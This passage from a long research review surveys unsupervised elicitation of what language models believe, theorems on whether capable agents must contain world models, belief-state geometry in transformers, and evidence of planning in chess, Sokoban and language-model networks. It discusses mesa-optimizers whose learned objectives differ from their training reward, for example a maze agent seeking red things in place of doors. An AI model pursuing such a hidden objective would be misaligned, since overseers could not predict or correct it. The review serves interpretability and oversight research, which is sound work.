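Burns and colleagues tested six research models, all far less capable than today's, on ten sets of questions. Across the five models that hadn't already trained on most of the questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. The most promising result came from the model UnifiedQA. When its input began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but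 the probe's accuracy did not fall. Most of the other models weren't misled by the wrong answers, so they offered little test of this advantage.

A probe that labels every true statement false and every false statement true has the same loss as one that labels them all correctly. Burns and colleagues reported whichever labeling was more accurate, which requires knowing the correct answers. They suggested that statements joined by "and" could in principle be used to identify the right labeling without those answers.

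### Other features that pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question instead of truth. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "yes" statement and 0 for the "no" statement when the question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, and a probe for truth can do no better. If training does find truth, something other than the loss must therefore be responsible. The proof doesn't show that training will find a probe like the letter-counting one, or that a simple probe could compute such a property from the activations.

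Farquhar and colleagues then tested what the probes learn to detect. They gave the research model Chinchilla-70B a set of film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes were meant to detect whether a review was positive, and they had done this well on the original prompts. With the extra words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

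A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, described in the prompt as an expert. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have been detecting whether Alice's word matched the final label. In a third test, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes trained with contrast-consistent search predicted the answers she would give about companies, although the prompt never included her answer to the question being tested.

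Two methods that find the most prominent pattern in the activations, without using the consistency rule, mostly behaved like contrast-consistent search. This suggests that the rule contributed little even when contrast-consistent search succeeded. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failure similarly. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, which is the word "yes" or "no", but the next most prominent difference may not be truth.

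Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more laws of probability would single out the truth, because representing the beliefs of many people and groups would help a model predict human writing. An intelligent person's mistaken beliefs can be as coherent as correct ones. More laws would rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but they might not distinguish the model's own beliefs from its predictions of what Alice would say.

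### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by relying less on logic. Their method, internal coherence maximization, works with a model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels *D* with a high score:

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all the other labelled examples})-I(D)$$

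The sum measures how well the model can predict the label $y_i$ of each example $x_i$ given all the other labeled examples. *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The second compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. Logic requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The method favours the set in which honesty and correct code are more harmless, because the model can most easily predict those labels from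 each other. This choice comes from what the model learned about harm in its original training.

On a test of common misconceptions, a Llama 3.1 model trained this way reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for one trained on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search on the same test, where it reached 63.0%. Their own method did nearly as well as correct labels at checking mathematical solutions, and better than ordinary human labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. They were initially very sceptical of these results, so one of them replicated the work independently with different code. They then used a version of the method to train a research assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics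 and coding.

The logical rules mainly prevented the search from giving every example the same label. Without them, the best results were often just as good, but the search failed more often. Wen and colleagues think mutual predictability matters more than the rules, and that it may also enforce subtler kinds of consistency that simple rules miss. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) uses "coherence" for something close to mutual predictability, the probability that the original model assigns to a whole set of answers. Coherence in this sense is more like Solomonoff's preference for short programs than like safety from a Dutch book, because it depends on the model's prior expectations.

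The method fails when those expectations don't include the concept the researchers want. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the method did no better than guessing which poems she would prefer, since the model had no information about her taste. The problem is harder when the model does represent the truth but something else is more prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets with this problem, others with unbalanced labels, and others with questions that have no clear answer. None of the techniques they tested performed reliably on any of the three.

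### What connects coherence to truth

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A logical inductor can't remain confidently wrong about provable sentences, because its prices must also take account of a deductive process, a growing list of proved sentences. If a market kept a false statement of arithmetic at 0.9 and its negation at 0.1, a trader who bet on both would make nothing, but another trader could exploit the market once the negation was proved.

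Contrast-consistent search uses the coherence part of this arrangement but not the list. A probe that follows Alice's opinions avoids a guaranteed loss on any combination of bets on a statement and its negation, but it would lose money to a trader who knew some of the right answers.

Dragonevskiy's experiments with small research models show what can happen without such a connection. He trained a 1.5-billion-weight model to answer factual questions, and added a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make from its inconsistencies. The penalty almost eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations, but in two of four runs the model's answers to simple chains of reasoning became no better than guessing. Some of its beliefs collapsed to 0.5, while others became extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. When he also penalised wrong probabilities on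 statements with known answers, eight of ten runs met his standard for stability, and factual accuracy was slightly higher than in models trained without either penalty. The result was less stable in a 7-billion-weight model, where one of four runs lost its factual accuracy.

Dragonevskiy says that he borrowed the idea of traders with limited abilities from logical induction. His traders may combine only a few related claims at a time, because checking a large set of beliefs for complete coherence can take an impractical amount of computing. The other main studies use related ideas with different origins. Andrews and Sarkar build on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's 1937 results on betting and coherence. Paleka and colleagues took their market from research on prediction markets, and Burns and colleagues base their loss on the elementary rule for negation. Paleka and colleagues do not cite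 the logical induction paper, and neither do Farquhar and colleagues or Wen and colleagues. Logical induction explains why some of these methods fail, but researchers found the failures without it.

As a remedy, the theory also suggests fitting a probe or a model to facts that people can check and hoping that it stays accurate on those they can't. A logical inductor does something similar when traders who did well on proved sentences gain influence over the prices of unproved ones. But its list of proved sentences eventually includes every provable one, while people may never be able to check the claims that matter most about an advanced AI system. Canavan and colleagues tested this remedy too, by training models on easy questions and evaluating them on harder ones. This training was no more reliable on their datasets than methods that used no correct answers, and combining the two approaches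 helped only partly.

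## Whether capable systems must contain world models

Coherence doesn't guarantee that a forecaster is right about anything, but an agent that reliably achieves its goals must be right about some things, because its success depends on how the world works. If someone could prove what every competent system must contain, interpretability researchers would know what to look for before examining any activations. Several researchers have tried to prove that competent systems must contain world models, which are internal representations from which a system can predict the consequences of actions.

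### The good regulator theorem

In cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, a regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. They wrote that people had previously regarded making a model as optional, and believed they had shown it to be necessary.

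Conant and Ashby proved a much weaker result. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby treat this fixed rule as the model, but the rule may prescribe the same action in every state. Suppose a controller that can see the weather has to keep a cellar dry, and closing the drain cover works in any weather. The simplest successful controller always closes the cover, so its rule can't be used to predict the weather.

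Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) makes the same objection to this theorem and to a related principle from control theory. Both define a model so loosely that the definition covers systems that don't use one. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says the title and summary of the theorem's original paper may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps part of the original intuition by showing that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model. However, that interpretation need not correspond to anything a researcher could find in a network.

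### Wentworth's selection theorems

Wentworth also proposed a repair: an information bottleneck can force the regulator to build a real model. Suppose the regulator watches the weather for a week but can keep only a short note. It learns only afterwards whether its job is to protect a cellar, water a garden or choose a day for a picnic. The note "close the cover" would be useless for two of these jobs. To do well at whichever job comes up, the regulator has to record something about how likely rain is.

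In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth turned this kind of result into a research programme. A selection theorem describes what sort of agent a process such as evolution, market competition or machine learning will select for across a broad class of environments. He wants these theorems to establish what kind of thing a goal or a world model is. Theorists usually represent goals as utility functions but disagree about what the inputs to those functions should be. Wentworth notes that coherence theorems use the outcomes of bets, while AI researchers often use states of the world. Human goals seem to concern things that people can only infer.

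The answer also depends on the environment. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the example of Pac-Man, where a picture of the screen contains everything a player needs to know. An agent that stored only the current picture would do well there, but it would fail in a game where enemies can hide.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result that avoids the triviality of the good regulator theorem. They consider an environment with a finite number of fully visible states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The rules of the environment are transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, each giving the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A world model is an approximation of these probabilities.

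The agent receives goals and chooses actions to achieve them. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine simple goals into sequences, and a goal can allow several alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of simple goals or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

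A researcher can extract a transition probability by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. The researcher asks it to push the door ten times and lets it choose whether success means the door opening at most *r* times or more than *r* times. When *r* is 2, the door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice, so a perfect robot chooses "more than". When *r* is 3, the door has a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so the robot switches to "at most". A switch at 3 shows that the door's chance of opening on each push is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 1,000 pushes, the range would be about 0.001 wide.

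An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, so its choices reveal less. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate $\hat P$ is still at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.3, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, this limit is about 0.07. A much worse agent, with a δ of 0.5, has a limit of about 0.09. Increasing the depth to 10,001 while keeping δ at 0.1 reduces the limit to about 0.007. So an agent that can pursue very long goals must encode an accurate model even if it often fails. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the limit at a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1 is almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the standard even if its model contained very little information about rare accidents.

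Agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action don't need a world model. They have to pick the action most likely to succeed, but they don't need to represent how likely that is. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can narrow down the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect.

They tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a toy environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

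### Nayebi's betting argument

Real agents usually see only part of their environment, and Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know about the rest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their approach, but Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University says the extension covers only goals that the agent can fully observe. Nayebi's own paper, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), gives a different answer by treating predictions as bets.

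In his setup, a history is everything the agent has seen and done so far. The agent bets on whether some event will happen after a given series of actions, and succeeds if it is right. Suppose the event's probability differs from one half by a margin *m*. The best achievable chance of success is then ½ + *m*. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability *w*, it loses the following fraction of that chance, which Nayebi calls its regret:

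$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

For an event with a probability of 0.9, the margin is 0.4. An agent that makes the wrong bet a quarter of the time succeeds 70% of the time instead of 90%, so its regret is about 0.22.

The argument for memory compares two histories that end with the same observation. Suppose a robot is looking at a closed door. In one history it saw a guard unlock the door a minute ago, and in the other it saw the guard lock it. The door looks the same either way, but a push has a 0.9 chance of opening it if the guard unlocked it and a 0.1 chance if the guard locked it. A robot that remembers what the guard did can win 90% of its bets on whether a push will open the door.

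If the robot's memory merges the two histories, it has to bet "it will open" with the same probability *q* in both. Its chances of winning are then

$$\text{unlocked: }0.1+0.8q\qquad\qquad\text{locked: }0.9-0.8q$$

These average 0.5 whatever *q* is, so the robot's regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. The robot can't reduce this by betting differently, because it loses after one history whatever it gains after the other.

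Nayebi applies this to an agent's average performance over many histories and bets. If a fraction *f* of an evaluation consists of merged pairs like this one, each with a bet that separates them, the agent's average regret is at least 0.44 × *f*. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 can therefore have merged such pairs in at most about 4.5% of the evaluation. The agent may fail badly at some bets if its average is good enough, whereas Richens and colleagues need their bound to hold for every goal they use in the extraction. Nayebi also allows agents to choose at random, as many trained systems do.

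These bets show only which outcome the agent considers more likely. An agent would bet on an event whether it thought the probability was 0.6 or 0.9. To estimate the probability the agent assigns, a researcher can let it choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.72 and there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent prefers betting on the event to entering seven of the ten lotteries, which gives an estimate of 0.7. With ten lotteries, Nayebi's bound on the root-mean-square error is 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 0.01.

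Some facts cannot be determined however well the agent performs. Suppose a hidden coin toss controls a lamp, so that it comes on half the time whether or not someone presses a button. The button might do nothing, or pressing it might reverse the result of the toss. The chances are the same in both cases, but if nobody pressed the button and the lamp came on, a press would have made no difference in the first case and would have kept the lamp off in the second. Nayebi uses a mathematical version of this example to prove that knowing the effects of every action does not generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

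He also proves that two agents must have matching memories if both do almost perfectly on the same bets and neither remembers any distinction that those bets don't require. One robot might store "unlocked" as a 1 and another as a 7, but one memory can always be translated into the other. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), Nayebi notes that this translation can be arbitrarily complicated. The second condition is also unrealistic for a language model, which retains far more about a text than any particular set of bets would require.

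### What the theorems leave open

Both researchers' results concern information, but don't specify where in a network it lies or in what form. Richens and colleagues' algorithm needs only the agent's choices, so it works even if the weights are secret. If an agent looked up every action in an enormous list of goals and histories, the algorithm would recover the transition probabilities from its choices, but someone who inspected the agent would find only the list and no predictor. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model for planning or anything else.

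The same algorithm can recover an agent's model of the world, even a mistaken one, if the researcher assumes that the agent performs well according to that model rather than in reality. This could help overseers find out where an AI system's beliefs are wrong, but it assumes that the system has a model to recover.

Nayebi's theorem about memory constrains the inside of an agent slightly more, because the agent must be in different states after histories that call for opposite bets. But the difference could be spread across thousands of activations in a form that no simple probe can read. A language model can also meet this requirement without summarising anything, since it can look back at all the text in its current conversation. The theorem therefore rules out forgetting the guard without requiring any activation to represent "the door is probably unlocked".

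### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted the form of a representation and then looked for it. They trained toy transformers on strings of symbols from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. Someone who sees only the symbols has to work out which state the process is probably in.

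One of their examples generates strings of the form 01R01R01R, where each R is a random 0 or 1. It has three hidden states, depending on whether the next symbol is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random one. A reader who starts at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. This is her belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states that the observations so far support. If she then sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random symbol that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so she gives a probability of 2/3 to the random symbol coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. In general, a belief state η changes after a symbol *x* according to

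$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the table $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If the next symbol is a 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to follow, so each symbol has a 50% chance of coming next, as at the start. But the belief state is different. At the start there was a 1/6 chance that the next two symbols would both be 0, and now this is impossible. A network trained only to predict the next symbol therefore benefits from keeping more information than its current prediction requires, because that information improves later predictions.

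Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state. Every new symbol moves the point by a fixed rule. Mess3 is a process with three hidden states and three symbols, and applying its rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on Mess3 would contain this fractal.

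To look for the fractal, they recorded the network's 64 activations at the end of its last layer for every possible input and calculated the correct belief state for each. They then used linear regression to fit a probe whose three outputs came as close as possible to the correct belief state. The fractal appeared when they plotted the probe's outputs.

A regression with 64 inputs might have produced the fractal by itself, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

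Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network represents more than its next prediction. The process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and it has 36 possible belief states. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. However, Shai and colleagues could recover the belief states only by combining the activations from all the layers.

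This is a good example of theory guiding interpretability, at least for toy networks, because nobody would have looked for that fractal without a reason to expect it. The theory explains why the information should be there, but not why a linear probe can read it. A hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so the linear form seems to come from training. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use these representations to update their beliefs.

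### From toy networks to language models

Researchers soon found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. In a transformer, attention is the part that moves information between positions in a text. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) uses the theory to interpret attention as moving information around the triangle of beliefs.

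*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language, with a hidden variable that has eight possible states. A regression recovered a noisy version of the correct beliefs from a research model trained on the text. But regression on a control model that had seen the eight states just as often did almost as well, with an R² about 0.08 lower. After enough text from one state, any reader can guess which state it is, so most of the fit didn't depend on knowing how one state leads to another.

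The most direct evidence about language models comes from Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six openly released models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, prompts of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the 40 hidden Markov models themselves, so sequences from those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. The language models' predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes could then recover the correct belief states from the activations, with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

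Some of that fit has a simpler explanation. When Balcells and colleagues fed the models strings without the long-range structure, the probes still fitted surprisingly well for most types of process, though usually less well than on the real strings. For Mess3, the correct next-letter probabilities determine the belief state, so no linear probe can show which of these a model represents. For two of the other three types, the activations contained information about the belief state that the next-letter probabilities could not explain.

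Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by that state, particularly when the researchers intervened in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief state didn't move the predictions towards the same target. These results suggest that the models use the representation. But every belief state includes a prediction of the next letter, and the researchers acknowledge that this prediction alone might have caused the shift.

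The theory has therefore been applied to publicly available models, although they are much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots and the text was artificial. Nobody knows the correct belief states for ordinary text, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to do without them by searching Google's open model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity on such text forms a triangle or a similar shape. If the model is tracking a mixture of possibilities, a point's position in the shape should predict the next word better than any single feature does.

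Levinson found 13 candidates. Five passed this test in at least one part of the shape, while none of three randomly assembled control groups did. Only one of the five had corners with clear enough meanings to test by intervention. These corners seemed to stand for first-, second- and third-person writing, but the second-person corner was not reliably recognisable. This group also failed the prediction test in the middle of the triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they don't yet show that language models represent their beliefs about ordinary text this way.

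### How much the results owe to agent foundations

Shai and colleagues took their prediction from computational mechanics, which began as a study of how far chaotic systems can be predicted. Control theorists have used belief states since the early 1970s to decide how to act with incomplete information. Nayebi's proofs combine a standard analysis of regret from statistical learning theory with predictive-state representations, which describe a situation by the probabilities that various tests will succeed. The bets in his proofs resemble those made against a logical inductor, but he relates them to research on scoring forecasts and on game-theoretic probability. None of these results depends on logical induction.

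Agent foundations contributed more to the choice of question. Nayebi takes the idea of a selection theorem from Wentworth, though he names Richens and colleagues' paper as an important inspiration. Researchers in the field are now working on related theorems themselves. Altair, for example, co-wrote a 2026 paper on world models in agents that maximise reward.

The agents in these theorems are dualistic, meaning that their environments don't contain them. The grain-of-truth problem therefore doesn't arise, and an agent could store a complete model of its world. Similarly, a toy transformer has more than enough dimensions to represent beliefs about three hidden states. Shai and colleagues point out that a complete belief state for natural language, or even a board game, would need more dimensions than a network has. The network would have to compress it, and every embedded agent likewise has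 to decide what information to keep.

A system could represent the world with fewer numbers by tracking its parts separately, an idea that *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) pursues. Ten variables with three states each have 59,049 combinations, and a belief about all the combinations needs 59,048 numbers. If the variables are independent, separate beliefs about each need only 20 numbers in total. If the variables are related, a network that tracked them separately would lose information about how they are connected.

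## Whether planning can be found inside a network

A network that tracks its surroundings may only react to them, without planning. In discussing subsystem alignment, Demski and Garrabrant worried that training might produce a program that searches for ways to achieve an aim of its own. If a network runs such a search, the search takes place in its activations, where researchers may be able to find it.

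### What counts as a learned optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do best by an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer, not the cap, did the searching. Similarly, a trained network is the result of a search but counts as a mesa-optimizer only if it runs one itself. The term refers to the network itself, not to a separate agent hidden inside it. It is narrower than Taylor's "subsystem reasoning", which covers any reasoning that the designers don't understand.

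Hubinger and colleagues give an example of how a mesa-optimizer could end up with the wrong objective. A network gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its score would be the same either way. The difference would appear only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

The definition is hard to test because it concerns the algorithm a network runs, and a network that has memorised the right move for every position could play exactly like one that searches. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find the options, their scores and the objective in the activations, but the definition doesn't specify what these would look like there. It also doesn't specify whether an objective spread across thousands of weights counts as explicit. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't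 know whether search was necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective, so finding no search would not rule out a goal. Experimenters have mostly tested narrower claims.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a deployed chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-programmed search through future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search, retrained the network slightly to work without earlier positions, and studied it alone. The network has 109 million weights and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

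Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network uses information about the rook's move when it chooses the knight's.

They tested this with activation patching, which means replacing some of a network's activations with those from a different input. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the position that had a large effect on the network's choice but little effect on the weaker version's. They then ran the network on the original position while replacing the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the changed position. If *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct first move, they measured the fall in its log odds:

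$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Patching the square where the third move lands, such as h4, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

They also found that one attention head (a unit that moves information between squares) often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move's square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

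This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move. But it might only be recognising a familiar kind of sacrifice and its usual follow-up, without working through the moves. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares that line with others.

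*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences learned in training can override the look-ahead. If so, someone who had found the look-ahead mechanism could still mispredict the network's move.

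### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a toy network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or built-in planning procedure. The network's activations form a grid that matches the board.

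For each square, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the network's activations whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. A second probe predicted the player's movements. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving, as you would expect if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

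To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as "never" and point the player or a box towards the long one. When they changed the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. Changes based on random probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels. The network therefore acts on the plans, but it could be producing routes from learned patterns without comparing them. The evidence that it evaluates plans and rejects bad ones came from individual examples.

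*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction explicit by defining a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. In a network of the same design with 1.29 million weights, the researchers' probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations to alter the probe's reading redirected the box in 49% of cases on difficult levels. The player sometimes walked in circles early in a level, and its plan improved faster while it did. Forcing it to wait six steps eliminated about 75% of this circling. But the researchers couldn't find any scores attached to competing plans, and they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search.

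A later study of the same network supports a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found they could read the plan without a probe, because particular activations directly record which way a box or the player will go. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store paths. Erasing what these 59 had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

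They then worked out from the weights how the network builds a path:

1. The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and targets.
2. Certain weights extend these pieces, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. An obstacle produces negative activations, which the same weights pass back along the path until the last few steps, or the whole path, disappear.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

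When the researchers removed the weights that let two such routes suppress each other, both stayed active. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had been trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This is strong evidence that they had understood the mechanism.

It also partly answers the embedded agency question of whether a trained network predicts the results of actions it doesn't take. This network briefly represents a route it will reject, using weights that encode how each push changes a box's position. Those weights form part of a world model, though the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't guarantee a world model here, because it assumes that an agent can always return to any earlier state.

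Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose values differ from its training reward. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the strength of a path's activations doesn't depend on its length. The network usually prefers shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. The conclusion that it is a mesa-optimizer is debatable. Path strength decides between routes, as a score would, but the network may just let growing paths compete without estimating how good each outcome would be. It is unclear whether such competition meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires search guided by an explicitly represented objective.

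### Rhymes chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a deployed language model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "a starving rabbit". They built a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's calculations using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and choose a rhyme only at the last word.

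They then changed these features in the model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote different words before the ending to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, they added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, this kind of change had no effect at other positions.

However, adding a strong feature shows what the model can do with it, which may be more than the model does without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, their tool may have missed the plan, or there may not have been one. One altered line described a bot "who tried to be helpful and green", so the model can reach a chosen ending without preparing for it well.

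*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words before it. For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "an" before it can write "accountant". Of the openly released Qwen-3 models tested, only the one with 14 billion weights reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing features for the planned word made the model less likely to choose "an".

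The same models did much less backward planning in poems. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words these models wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. Even the 14-billion-weight model seldom planned several words ahead.

Models of similar size can also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing the activations at the line break controls the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

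*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the strongest result from 2026 on a larger model. It compares openly released models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and it worked better on larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information. At around layer 30 of this model, the source of the rhyme moves from the first line's last word to the line break, and five attention heads account for about 90% of the transfer. The other models kept relying on the first line's last word, and patching the line break had almost no effect on them. Probes alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that all these models plan their rhymes at the line break.

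### Foresight, search and goals

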